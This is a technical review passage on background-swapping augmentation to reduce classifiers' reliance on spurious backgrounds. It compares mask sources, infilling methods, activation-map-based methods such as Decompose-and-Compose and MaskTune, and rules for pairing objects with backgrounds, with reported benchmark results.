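Roder and Schweighofer used the exact bird masks in Waterbirds to create three sets of patch labels. The reference set counted a patch as foreground if the bird filled at least a quarter of it, the generous set if it contained even one pixel of bird, and the strict set only if the bird filled it completely. Compared with the reference labels, training detectors on the generous labels led to slightly lower worst-group accuracy. Training them on the strict labels led to a large drop in worst-group accuracy and a smaller drop in average accuracy. Nauen and colleagues enlarged or shrank ForAug's masks on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and trained only on composites. Accuracy stayed about the same when they enlarged the masks but fell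 quickly when they shrank them.

A mask that is too small damages both the cut-out and the background. The cut-out loses parts that identify the object, and a strict patch rule removes thin parts first because they rarely fill a patch. The lost parts stay in the background, where they can end up next to a bird of the other class. A mask that is too large keeps the whole object and leaves none of it in the background. It also carries a rim of the old surroundings into the composite, but most of the visible background comes from another picture and often conflicts with that rim.

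The rim of background that an enlarged mask leaves around an object is still a weak shortcut, which would explain the small loss that Roder and Schweighofer found. The ForAug test is weaker evidence here because it measured accuracy rather than reliance on the background. A strip of water around a duck can help a classifier on ordinary test photographs, so stable accuracy doesn't prove that enlarged masks remove the shortcut as well as accurate ones do.

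There is also a limit to how large a mask can safely be. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, distorted masks deliberately in self-supervised training, where a network learns without labels by giving similar features to two altered versions of the same photograph. One of their methods turns the background grey. Another pastes in random backgrounds, and also shows the network a different picture on the same background, which it must learn to tell apart. With a network that reached 67.7% on ImageNet without either method, the gains in percentage points were:

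| Mask | Grey background | Swapped background |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Rotated by up to 25° | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| Shifted by up to 25% of the object's size | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Rectangular box around the object | +0.1 | +1.0 |

Cutting out objects with a box removed nearly all of the benefit of grey backgrounds and half the benefit of swapping, even though a box contains the whole object. The corners of a box can include a lot of scenery, so a mask that extends past the object seems to be harmless only if the extra border is fairly thin. For swapping, shifting the mask was worse than using a box. This fits the other results, because a shifted mask also cuts off part of the object.

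### What to put in the hole

The quality of the infilling matters little. AutoBackSwap normally fills the holes with AOT-GAN, a neural network trained to complete pictures. Roder and Schweighofer compared it with five simple fills: shuffled patches from the rest of the background, shuffled pixels, the background's average colour, a fixed grey, and random noise. AOT-GAN did best, but it beat the average colour by only about two points in worst-group accuracy and one in average accuracy. Shuffled patches and pixels did about as well as the average colour, and grey and noise did worst.

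ForAug's results agree. Compared with LaMa, Attentive Eraser takes about 14 times as much computation, but on TinyImageNet it raised the accuracy of one small vision transformer by 1.1 points and lowered that of another by 0.5, differences no larger than the variation between training runs. *Bg-Mix* (Srivastava, Grah and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from virus detection in electron microscope images, using virus particles pasted onto other backgrounds. Filling the holes smoothly from the surrounding pixels raised the detection score by an average of 1.2 points, and leaving them black raised it by 1.1. Enlarging an empty square of the background to full size, which avoids holes, raised it by only about half as much.

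The likely reason is that the fill doesn't predict the label. If every class appears on backgrounds from every class, a grey patch is as common behind landbirds as behind waterbirds, so learning the patch doesn't help the network tell them apart. The pasted object may also cover part of the patch. The old object still needs to be removed, because accuracy drops a great deal when ForAug pastes onto backgrounds that still contain their own objects.

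The choice of fill matters much more when the emptied scene is itself a training image. Chang and colleagues label such scenes "not duck", so every filled hole is paired with a "not" label. On Waterbirds test images with mismatched backgrounds, standard training scored 76.1%. Adding emptied scenes filled in by a neural network raised this to 85.6%, but filling the holes with noise or shuffled pixels lowered it to 73.2% and 71.7% respectively, apparently because the classifier learned to detect the fill rather than the bird's absence.

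Their results on ImageNet-9 support this explanation. When they filled the holes with repeated strips of background, accuracy on original photographs hardly changed, but accuracy on same-class composites fell from 71.0% to 58.8%. The backgrounds of those composites also contain repeated strips, so the network may have learned to associate the strips with the object's absence.

The outline of the hole can also reveal what was removed, because a duck-shaped patch of grey still shows a duck's shape. Chang and colleagues therefore removed whole boxes on ImageNet-9 instead of tracing the object. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify individual jaguars from the background alone. Blacking out the animal left its silhouette, which carries information about its pose and the framing of the photograph, so they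 filled the hole with a generative model.

### When the infilling brings the object back

Xiao and colleagues filled holes with repeated strips of background because a neural network might bring back clues to the class. In the worst case, the network paints the object itself back in. If a few tail feathers remain at the edge of a hole in a pond, for example, the most natural way to fill it is with a duck. If a program then pastes a landbird onto that scene, the composite shows both a waterbird and a landbird but has the label "landbird". To avoid this, AutoBackSwap uses a generous mask when it removes the object from the background.

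An infilling model can redraw an erased object even when no part of it is left in the picture. *CLIPAway* (2024) reports that diffusion models, which build up a picture by removing noise in many steps, may restore the object even when the text prompt specifies only "background". *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two related errors: the model may invent something unrelated to the scene, or it may follow the shape of the hole and fill it with a similarly shaped object. The paper reduces both errors by also training the model with enlarged and reshaped masks, so that the hole's outline gives less information about the erased object. Crowded scenes are even harder because, according to *EraseLoRA* (2025), many removal models don't explicitly separate the other objects in a picture from its background, and can leave traces of the erased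 object.

Automatic checks can catch some of these failures. The score in *OmniPaint* (2025) measures how well the filled region matches its surroundings and subtracts points for object-like shapes inside it. ForAug's formula would also penalize a repainted goldfinch, which would raise $\bar p_{\text{bg}}$ and lower the pair's score. It would probably miss an invented object of another class, because it only checks for the original label.

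### Choosing a source of masks

Saliency detectors can also find the object to cut out. They look for whatever stands out in a picture, without knowing its class. *Distilling Localization for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) lists two assumptions behind older versions: pixels at the edge of the picture are probably background, and high-contrast outlines probably belong to the object. The first fails when an animal extends past the edge of the frame, and the second when it blends into the grass. Newer detectors learn from examples, but they may still select a dog's owner along with the dog. To guard against poor masks, *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022) uses a mask only if it covers at least 5% of the picture.

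Training a saliency detector may not require human labels. Ryali and colleagues compared a detector trained on 10,553 hand-made masks with one trained without any human annotation. After long training, the networks that used the two detectors had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet.

Models that take text prompts can find the object named by the label if they recognise the word. *SAM 3* (2025) reports difficulty with specialised terms, such as aircraft types and medical vocabulary, and with unusual image types, such as thermal images, though a small number of human labels helps the model adapt. It works well on familiar animals with little help. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues used its masks unedited for 1,895 jaguar photographs, and in Spawrious it failed to find the dog in fewer than 0.1% of images, usually because the dog was tiny. *LiWi* (2026) combines masks from several models because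 a single model may miss thin structures, accessories or parts of the boundary.

A class-activation map can also provide a rough mask, using only a classifier trained on the ordinary labels. The other sources compare as follows:

| Source of masks | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human masks | An outline for every training image | Too expensive for large datasets |
| Boxes with GrabCut | A box for every image, and ideally a check of the results | The cut-out keeps some of the old background |
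| Saliency detectors | No new labels, if a trained detector is available | The mask includes striking objects that the label doesn't name |
| SAM-type models | No new labels; about 240 GPU-hours for ImageNet, including infilling with LaMa | The model misses some of several objects or doesn't know a specialised term |
| Small trained detectors | A few hundred labelled images; just over four hours of work for Waterbirds | Coarse edges include some background or cut off thin parts |

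## Finding the object with class-activation maps instead of annotation

A class-activation map is a heat map of the image regions that raised a classifier's score for a class. If these regions cover the object, a program can use them as a mask, and nobody has to draw outlines or mark patches. But background swapping is meant for classifiers that rely on the background, and the map of such a classifier may highlight the background instead of the object.

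### Computing the map

An image network such as ResNet-50 turns a picture into a grid of features. Each cell of the grid corresponds to a region of the picture and contains one number per channel, where each channel responds to some visual pattern. $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. A map of the common Grad-CAM type weights each channel by its influence on the score $s_c$ for class $c$, then adds up the channels:

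$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\right).$$

The derivative measures how fast the score rises as a channel becomes more active in one cell, and $\alpha_k^c$ is its average over the grid. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map shows only evidence for the class. The program then rescales the map to the range 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the picture's size.

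ResNet-50 averages each channel over the grid and multiplies the averages by the weights $w_k^c$ of its last layer. The derivative is therefore $w_k^c/HW$ in every cell, and the map is proportional to $\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$ wherever this sum is positive. The average of this sum over the grid equals the class score, apart from a constant, so the map shows how much each region contributed to the score.

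In an invented example, a network has two channels, one for feathers and one for waves. A cell on the bird has the values 0.9 and 0.1, and a cell on the water has 0 and 0.8. If the score for "waterbird" weights feathers by 3 and waves by 1, the bird cell gets 2.8 and the water cell 0.8, so the map marks the bird. With the weights reversed, the bird cell gets 1.2 and the water cell 2.4, so the map marks the water.

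Even when the map marks the right thing, it makes a rough mask. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, measured the overlap between maps and true masks as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Maps from ordinary classifiers scored 0.45 on bird photographs, 0.51 on ImageNet-9 and 0.63 on flowers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Changing the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, compared maps for ImageNet photographs with a segmentation model's masks. A strict cut-off selected only 17% of the object, while a loose one selected 80% of the object but covered 55% of the picture.

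Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) point out in *BackMix* that a class-activation map highlights only the regions that best distinguish the class. If a bird's head is enough to identify it, the map may leave out the wings and tail. The AutoBackSwap experiments showed that missing part of the object is the more harmful kind of error. The map's grid is also coarse. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, ResNet-50 ends with 7 by 7 cells, fewer than the 8 by 8 patches that were already too coarse for AutoBackSwap.

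### Decompose-and-Compose: a cut-off for each picture

Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues' method, Decompose-and-Compose, chooses the cut-off separately for each picture by testing how much of it the classifier can do without. The program takes five steps:

1. It trains a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. It computes a map for each training picture and ranks the pixels by their map values.
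3. It hides the lowest-ranked 20% of the pixels, then 40%, 60% and 80%, and records the classifier's loss on the correct label each time.
4. It finds the elbow of the resulting curve, the point after which the loss rises steeply.
5. It splits the picture there. The pixels that are still visible form one part and the hidden pixels the other.

The loss should stay low while the program hides pixels that the classifier hardly uses, and jump once it starts to hide the ones that matter. To find the elbow, an algorithm called Kneedle rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, draws a straight line between the two ends of the curve, and picks the point farthest below the line. These invented losses show the calculation for one picture:

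| Share hidden | Loss | Share, rescaled | Loss, rescaled | Distance below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The elbow is at 60%, so the program keeps the top 40% of the pixels as one part. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues leave out the point at 100%, because hiding the whole picture always produces a high loss.

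With steps of 20%, the elbow can only fall at 20, 40 or 60%, since the two ends lie on the line by definition. The kept part therefore covers at least 40% of every picture. For a small bird, a mask this large is less likely to cut off a wing, but it leaves much of the old background in the composite.

The program then joins parts of two pictures with different labels. If $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the masks of pictures $i$ and $j$, the composite is

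$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = m_i \odot x_i + (1-m_i)\odot(1-m_j)\odot x_j + (1-m_i)\odot m_j\, b ,$$

with the label of picture $i$. The first term is the kept part of picture $i$. The second is whatever remains visible of picture $j$ after the program has removed that picture's own kept part, and the third fills the rest of the hole with the average colour $b$. Always pairing opposite labels has a side effect, because the new background then predicts the label in reverse.

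The program combines only pictures with a low loss, which on Waterbirds means the 60% of each batch with the lowest loss. When the classifier is confident and right, its map is more likely to highlight good evidence for the correct label. Most low-loss pictures also come from the large groups, such as waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Combining one of each produces a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so the program adds examples to the rare groups without needing group labels for the training pictures.

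Finally, the program retrains only the last layer, minimizing the loss on the original pictures plus $\alpha$ times the loss on the composites, with $\alpha = 10$ for Waterbirds. This can work because, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed, a network that relies on a shortcut has often already learned good features for the object. Everything after the initial training took about 19 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

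### When the map marks the shortcut

Suppose the classifier recognises waterbirds mainly by the water. The map of a waterbird on water then marks the water, and the map of a landbird on land marks the land. The program keeps the water from the first picture, removes the land from the second, and joins what is left into a landbird on water with the label "waterbird". In such composites the background always matches the label and the bird never does, so training on them strengthens the shortcut. The method works only if the classifier already relies mostly on the object, or if someone knows that it doesn't.

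The heat maps described earlier showed that the network relied more on the bird than on the background in Waterbirds, but more on the handwritten digit than on the vehicle in the car-and-truck dataset, Dominoes. The strength of the correlation can't explain this difference, since the digit matches the label in 90% of Dominoes pictures and the background matches it in 95% of Waterbirds pictures. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues suggest that the network's reliance on each part also depends on how easy that part is to learn, and telling a zero from a one is much easier than telling a car from a truck.

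They therefore run the method twice, once on the assumption that the map marks the object and once with the masks inverted, and keep the version with the higher worst-group accuracy on validation data. The two versions gave these validation results:

| Dataset | Map taken as the object | Map taken as the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4% | 22.6% |
| MetaShift | 79.0% | 45.0% |
| Dominoes | 19.6% | 89.2% |
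| CelebA | 84.6% | 83.9% |

On Waterbirds, MetaShift and Dominoes, the wrong assumption pushed accuracy on the worst group below 50%, the level of random guessing between two classes. But to find out which assumption is wrong, someone has to label the groups in the validation set, which must include pictures that break the correlation. AutoBackSwap instead requires a person to mark the object in a few hundred pictures, none of which needs an unusual background.

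The same choice also applies to the whole dataset, so either option mislabels some composites if the map marks the bird in some pictures and the water in others. Using only low-loss pictures reduces this risk, because their maps more strongly highlight whichever part the network relies on most. A variant that used every correctly classified picture did about equally well on Waterbirds and Dominoes, but scored 2.3 points lower on MetaShift and 5.8 lower on CelebA.

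The weakness of heat maps as explanations matters less here. Even if the values at the bird's location also contain information about the water, the map can still show where to cut out the bird.

### MaskTune: hiding whatever the map marks

*MaskTune* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) uses the map to find what the network should rely on less. It trains a network normally, then hides the pixels where the map's value is more than two standard deviations above the average for that picture. The network trains for one more pass on the masked pictures, with their original labels and nothing pasted into the gaps. The learning rate is small because faster or longer training made the network lose useful features.

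If the map marks the pond, hiding the marked region forces the network to rely on the duck, but if it marks the duck, the network has to predict "duck" from the rest of the image, including the pond. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues object that MaskTune assumes the map marks the shortcut, although on Waterbirds it usually doesn't. Taghanaki and colleagues describe a broader aim, which is to hide the clues the network found first, spurious or not, so that it learns to use additional ones. That could help when some clues are missing, but it doesn't ensure that the new clues belong to the object.

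MaskTune's results are mixed. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 80.8% to 86.4%. Both figures come from a corrected version of the dataset, because some of the original backgrounds contained birds and some species were mislabeled. Standard training scored only 60% on the uncorrected version. Later papers, including the one on Decompose-and-Compose, list the same 86.4% beside standard-training results of about 70%, which probably makes MaskTune's gain look larger than it was.

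On ImageNet-9, MaskTune raised accuracy on random-class composites from 75.6% to 78.6%. It also raised accuracy on same-class composites, so the background gap fell only from about 14 points to 12.5.

When Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues ran MaskTune on Dominoes, worst-group accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.8% for standard training, even though Dominoes should suit the method best because the map there does mark the shortcut. The threshold may be part of the reason, since at most a fifth of the pixels in any picture can lie two standard deviations or more above the average, and much of a large digit could therefore stay visible. On MetaShift, where the map mostly marks the object, MaskTune scored 66.3% and standard training 61.3%. Results varied widely between runs on both datasets, so neither difference is very reliable.

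### Results of Decompose-and-Compose

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues report these test results:

| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, Decompose-and-Compose | Average, standard training | Average, Decompose-and-Compose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 92.3% | 91.6% | 95.3% |
| MetaShift | 61.3% | 78.3% | 73.9% | 79.3% |
| Dominoes | 72.8% | 89.2% | 88.5% | 92.2% |
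| CelebA | 41.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% | 91.4% |

The images in Waterbirds and Dominoes were themselves made by pasting images together, so their parts separate more cleanly than those of a photograph. MetaShift is a better test of practical use because it consists of ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, and its test set shows them with objects and surroundings, such as furniture, that don't occur in training. Worst-group accuracy still rose by 17 points, and average accuracy also rose.

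The last-layer method of Kirichenko and colleagues, which trains on data with group labels, scored 92.3% on Waterbirds, 72.8% on MetaShift, 90.0% on Dominoes and 88.3% on CelebA. Decompose-and-Compose did about as well or better on the first three, though it used group labels only to choose settings.

It did worse on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut is gender, because few of the blond people are men. A good mask would separate the hair from the face, but the map covers only part of the hair, so both parts of the split picture contain some hair. This would explain why inverting the masks made almost no difference.

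The shape of the hair is also a shortcut, and the program pastes it along with the colour. By Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues' counts, 46% of the blond people have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the others, and only 0.6% are bald or wear a hat, compared with 8% of the others. Even a perfect mask would carry these differences into the composites.

Class balancing may also account for part of the 40-point gain on CelebA. For this dataset, the researchers retrained the last layer on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. Blond men are rare partly because blond people are rare, so balancing the two classes should help the worst group even without the composites.

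### Methods that depend less on a correct map

When a classifier gets a training picture wrong, the error is a clue to what the map marks. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) collects such pictures, for example a dog on a bed that the network classifies as a cat, and computes the map for the wrong answer, "cat", which will probably mark the bed. The method keeps this region and uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint everything else from the correct label. This produces more dogs on beds without group labels for the training pictures.

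The following table gives worst-group accuracy for standard training, for pictures that the generator made from the same photographs without a map, and for the full method:

| Dataset | Standard training | Generated without a map | Generated with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 62.2% | 68.8% | 75.3% |
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 73.5% | 77.9% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 64.5% | 69.6% |

The map accounts for about half of the gain on MetaShift and Waterbirds and about a fifth on CelebA. One likely weak point is that the network can also misclassify a dog simply because it looks like a cat, and the map then marks the dog itself. Another is that the method needs errors to work from, so the first stage may have to use a network that hasn't memorised the exceptions in its training data.

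Another way to avoid mislabelled composites is to give them no label. This is the approach of the 2023 paper by Xiao and colleagues, which concerns the fine-tuning of CLIP, meaning further training on a narrower dataset. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there from 63.4% to 75.9%, but lowered its average on five other test sets, such as sketches and objects in unusual places, from 48.7% to 44.2%. To prevent this loss, the program removes either the patches that the map marks or all the others, and fills the gaps with patches from another picture. It then adds a second term to the training loss:

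$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(g(f(x)), y) + \beta\, \lVert \hat{f}(\tilde{x}) - f(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the network in training, $g$ is its last layer, and $\hat f$ is a frozen copy of the original CLIP. The second term, up to a constant factor, penalises the network when its features for the edited picture $\tilde x$ differ from the original model's. If fine-tuning has trained the network to predict "butterfly" whenever there are flowers, the two sets of features should differ on flowers without a butterfly. The edited picture has no label, so an inaccurate class-activation map can't cause it to be mislabelled.

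The best version, which removes the marked patches, reached an average of 53.1% on the five test sets. Comparing features on unedited pictures gave 51.3%, and replacing random patches gave 52.7%, so the map added only 0.4 points. Replacing everything except the marked patches gave 52.6%, slightly less than replacing random patches. Most of these test sets also differ from ImageNet in style or selection rather than mainly in background, so the results are weak evidence about reliance on the background.

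BackMix uses the map only to clean up the picture that supplies the background. Wang and colleagues developed it for open-set recognition, where a classifier must name objects from known classes and reject everything else. Relying on the background is a particular problem here because the classifier can mistake an unknown animal in a familiar scene for a known one. They first tested background swapping with exact masks on twelve known and six unknown classes. Training on swapped backgrounds raised accuracy on known objects in unfamiliar scenes from 69.3% to 87.3% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 80.1% to 76.4%.

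The version without annotation works as follows:

1. The program takes the map of the picture that supplies the background, for that picture's correct class, and blanks out the top 25% of the pixels.
2. It cuts a square from the result, half as wide and half as high as the picture.
3. It pastes the square onto another training picture, which keeps its own label.
4. After each training step it updates the stored map, as 90% of the old map plus 10% of the new one. This smooths out the poor maps of the early stages.

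The picture that keeps its label loses at most a quarter of its area, so an error in the map does limited damage. But most of the old background also remains, so the method only weakens the link between object and scene.

Wang and colleagues argue that such a method doesn't need precise masks. If the program mistakes some background for the object, it still blanks out only a fixed share of the picture, so other parts of the background end up on pictures of every class. The network then learns that those parts don't predict the label, and its maps improve. This argument holds only if the object usually has higher map values than the background, which isn't the case with a shortcut as strong as the one in Dominoes.

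Their measure is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier is more confident about a random known picture than about a random unknown one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with six classes known and four unknown, BackMix raised a plain classifier's AUROC from 67.7% to 91.3% and a strong existing method's from 90.7% to 94.2%. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the plain classifier improved only from 89.9% to 91.3%, so its gain on CIFAR-10 was large largely because it started low. These tests measure how well a classifier rejects unknown objects, which could improve for reasons other than relying less on the background.

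### Maps compared with accurate masks

A network trained without labels has no class score from which to compute a map. For such networks, Mo and colleagues developed ContraCAM, which uses a score for how well the network distinguishes a picture from the others in its batch:

$$s(x) = \log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(x,x)/\tau)}{\exp(\text{sim}(x,x)/\tau) + \sum_{n}\exp(\text{sim}(x,x_n)/\tau)} .$$

"Sim" is the similarity between the network's features for two pictures, the $x_n$ are the other pictures in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the score responds to differences in similarity. The rest of the calculation is as before, except that ContraCAM ignores channels with negative weights. Those channels often respond to something that several pictures in the batch share, such as a similar object, and would cancel out part of the object on the map. Ignoring them raised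 the overlap with true masks on bird photographs from 0.29 to 0.46, about the same as the overlap for a classifier's map.

The score doesn't use labels, so ContraCAM marks whatever makes a picture distinctive rather than the features that predict a class. This can still be the wrong thing to mark, and in bird photographs the marked region often includes the branch.

Mo and colleagues also tested how much accuracy the rough masks cost. They trained the same kind of network without labels on ImageNet-9, using backgrounds swapped with the help of either ContraCAM or accurate masks, and then fitted a simple classifier on the original photographs. The results for one training method, MoCo v2, were:

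| Training | Originals | Random-class composites | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swapping | 89.2% | 60.3% | 20.6 points |
| Map, sharp cut-out | 89.0% | 63.5% | 18.7 points |
| Map, soft blend | 90.7% | 66.9% | 17.2 points |
| Accurate masks, sharp cut-out | 89.7% | 72.0% | 12.5 points |

Using the map to make a sharp cut-out reduced the background gap about a quarter as much as using accurate masks. The soft blend uses the map values directly, so a pixel with the value 0.7 becomes 70% old picture and 30% new background. It reduced the gap about 40% as much as accurate masks. The order was the same with a second training method, BYOL, where the gap was 21.3 points at baseline, 19.3 with the sharp cut-out, 17.5 with the soft blend and 14.4 with accurate masks.

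Mo and colleagues say blending helps because it accounts for the map's uncertainty at each pixel and because mixing two images is useful training in itself. Their tests on images damaged by noise, blur or fog support the second reason. With MoCo v2, the soft blend raised accuracy on these images from 31.8% to 44.4%, while accurate masks with sharp edges left it almost unchanged at 31.5%. A better result from blending therefore doesn't always mean that the network relies less on the background.

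Compared with exact masks, a small detector seems to lose much less performance than an activation map does. On a synthetic dataset of vehicles, Roder and Schweighofer got 87.2% worst-group accuracy with their detector and 90.1% with exact masks, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. They did not test activation maps, so the comparison relies on a separate experiment with a different dataset, training method and measure, and is only rough.

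Mo and colleagues tried repeating the process with a related method, which uses the maps to crop pictures around a single object. Training again on maps from the improved network brought no further gain, even though a network that relies less on the background should produce better maps.

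## Choosing which background each object gets, and how often

A program that has cut-out objects and emptied backgrounds needs a rule for pairing them. It can put each object back on its own background, or use a background from another image of the same class, from any image, or only from images of other classes. It can also use plain grey or a scene from an image generator. This choice determines whether the background still predicts the label in the composites, and the share of composites in the training set determines how much of the original correlation remains.

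### The arithmetic of the pairing rules

The two large groups in Waterbirds, 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, make a clean example because the background predicts the label perfectly in them. If the program makes one composite from each of these 4,555 birds, it produces on average:

| Source of the background | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
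|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 3,498 | 0 | 0 | 1,057 |
| Any image, drawn uniformly | 2,686 | 812 | 812 | 245 |
| A class drawn first, then one of its images | 1,749 | 1,749 | 529 | 529 |
| Opposite class | 0 | 3,498 | 1,057 | 0 |

Taking each bird's new background from another image of the same class changes the scenery but keeps the correlation between class and background. Sampling uniformly from all 4,555 backgrounds, 3,498 of which show land, puts 77% of landbirds and 77% of waterbirds on land. This makes class and background independent, but the groups formed by combining them remain very unequal in size. Choosing a class first, with equal probability for each, and then a background from that class puts both kinds of bird on land half the time and on water half the time. Neither of these two sampling rules requires background labels.

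With two classes, giving each object a background from the opposite class reverses the correlation, so the background is as informative as before. The problem shrinks as the number of classes grows. With $K$ equally common classes, a background that never comes from the object's own class carries $\log_2 \frac{K}{K-1}$ bits about the label. That is all of the label's 1 bit for two classes, 0.17 of 3.17 bits for nine, and almost nothing for a thousand. Decompose-and-Compose pairs opposite classes in two-class tasks, but it also trains on the original pictures, which have the opposite correlation. An equal mix of originals and opposite-class composites would produce the same 50/50 split as drawing the class first.

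The same arithmetic applies to the dose. Suppose a share $p$ of the training images are uniformly sampled composites and the rest are originals from the two large groups. The proportion of waterbirds among the pictures with water is then

$$P(\text{waterbird} \mid \text{water}) = 1 - 0.77\,p .$$

When 20% of the training images are composites, 85% of the images with water backgrounds show waterbirds. When 50% are composites, the figure is 62%. It falls to 23%, the share of waterbirds among all the birds, only when every training image is a composite. Using a small share of composites therefore makes the background a weaker clue to the type of bird, but still a useful one.

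### Does the rule matter in practice?

Roder and Schweighofer compared three rules that all make label and background independent. One draws land or water with equal probability and then a background of that type, which requires background labels. The other two are the class-first rule, which they use in their main experiments, and uniform sampling. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was:

| Rule | Trained on all four groups | Trained on the two large groups |
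|---|---|---|
| Background type first | 93.8% | 92.2% |
| Class first | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Uniform | 93.1% | 91.7% |

The standard deviation between runs was 0.4 to 0.9 points, about as large as the differences. In the last column the first two rules are the same, because every landbird there is on land and every waterbird on water. Roder and Schweighofer see a small advantage in drawing by background type. The safer reading is that an unequal mix of backgrounds does little harm once the label no longer depends on the background, at least with only two types of background.

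Same-class backgrounds are a different matter, since they preserve the correlation on purpose. They also look more natural: a duck lands on some other pond rather than in a kitchen. Nauen and colleagues tested whether this plausibility is worth keeping. They trained two small vision transformers, ViT-Ti and the somewhat larger ViT-S, and measured accuracy on ordinary test photographs:

| Backgrounds in the composites | ViT-Ti, TinyImageNet | ViT-S, TinyImageNet | ViT-S, ImageNet |
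|---|---|---|---|
| No composites | 66.1% | 68.3% | 79.1% |
| The object's own, infilled | 67.2% | 69.9% | not tested |
| Same class | 70.0% | 75.5% | 80.7% |
| Any class | 70.1% | 77.5% | 81.4% |

Pasting the object back onto its own background at a new size and position helped only slightly. Most of the gain came from new backgrounds, and implausible ones worked best for ViT-S. This is a little surprising, because the backgrounds in ordinary test photographs help identify the object, and composites with backgrounds from any class teach the network to ignore the background.

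An early study found the opposite order. Dundar and Garcia-Dorado (2017), in *Context Augmentation for Convolutional Neural Networks*, outlined the objects by hand in 500 photographs from STL-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They filled the holes with matching patches from the surroundings and trained a four-layer network ten times on each kind of image:

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
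|---|---|
| Originals | 47.4% |
| Backgrounds only | 31.3% |
| Objects on grey | 28.7% |
| Objects on the average colour of their own background | 36.7% |
| Objects on same-class backgrounds | 54.4% |
| Objects on backgrounds of any class | 48.5% |

The network learned slightly more from backgrounds without objects than from objects on grey. Same-class backgrounds gave 25,000 possible combinations and any-class backgrounds gave 250,000, but the network did almost six points better with same-class backgrounds. Dundar and Garcia-Dorado describe a trade-off in which new combinations reduce overfitting but the loss of background information lowers accuracy.

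The results probably disagree because Dundar and Garcia-Dorado trained only on composites, whereas ForAug also trains on unedited photographs. A network that sees some unedited photographs can still learn which objects and scenes usually go together. The ImageNet-9 results fit this explanation, since same-class backgrounds also gave slightly higher accuracy on original photographs when Xiao and colleagues trained only on composites. Dataset and network size may matter too, because ViT-Ti gained nothing from moving to any-class backgrounds. All these figures measure accuracy on ordinary photographs. Same-class backgrounds are the wrong choice for removing a shortcut, even when they give higher accuracy on those photographs.

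### Generated backgrounds

Swapping can only use scenes that are already in the dataset. If every photograph shows a pond or a forest, no composite will show a desert. An image generator can supply one, and several recent methods keep the real object and generate a new background. AGA (2025) uses a language model to write scene descriptions, a diffusion model to turn them into images, and a segmentation model to cut out the object that goes on top. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, places AGA alongside SGD-Mix and OntoAug, which also preserve the object and vary the background.

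Nauen and colleagues object that this changes more than it needs to. Uniform swapping breaks the joint distribution of objects and backgrounds but leaves each background as common as before. Generated scenes also change which backgrounds occur, and they carry over any biases the generator has. If the descriptions depend on the class, they could also bring back the correlation, because a language model given the word "duck" may well suggest a lake.

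Nauen and colleagues compared the two approaches on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with CutMix as a baseline:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | Preparation on an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 90.2% | 78.9% | none |
| AGA | 89.8% | 80.5% | 99.8 hours |
| ForAug | 91.7% | 80.9% | 2.5 hours |

The methods differ much more clearly in computation than in accuracy, where the gap for ViT-S is well within the variation between runs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of generating the scenes. AGA had two generated pictures per photograph, so the network saw the same three versions of each object 100 times each. ForAug could choose a new background in each of 300 passes through the data, and some of its lead may come from this variety.

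Pasting onto a generated scene also leaves a visible mismatch between object and surroundings. *Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets* (2026) therefore combines them inside the diffusion model. The program encodes the object into the model's compressed representation and shrinks the mask to match. As the model removes noise, the program keeps the masked region close to the object and generates the rest from the text description, and the decoder then turns the result into one picture. This should blend the object in better than pasting does, but passing the object through the model could blur small markings that distinguish one species from another.

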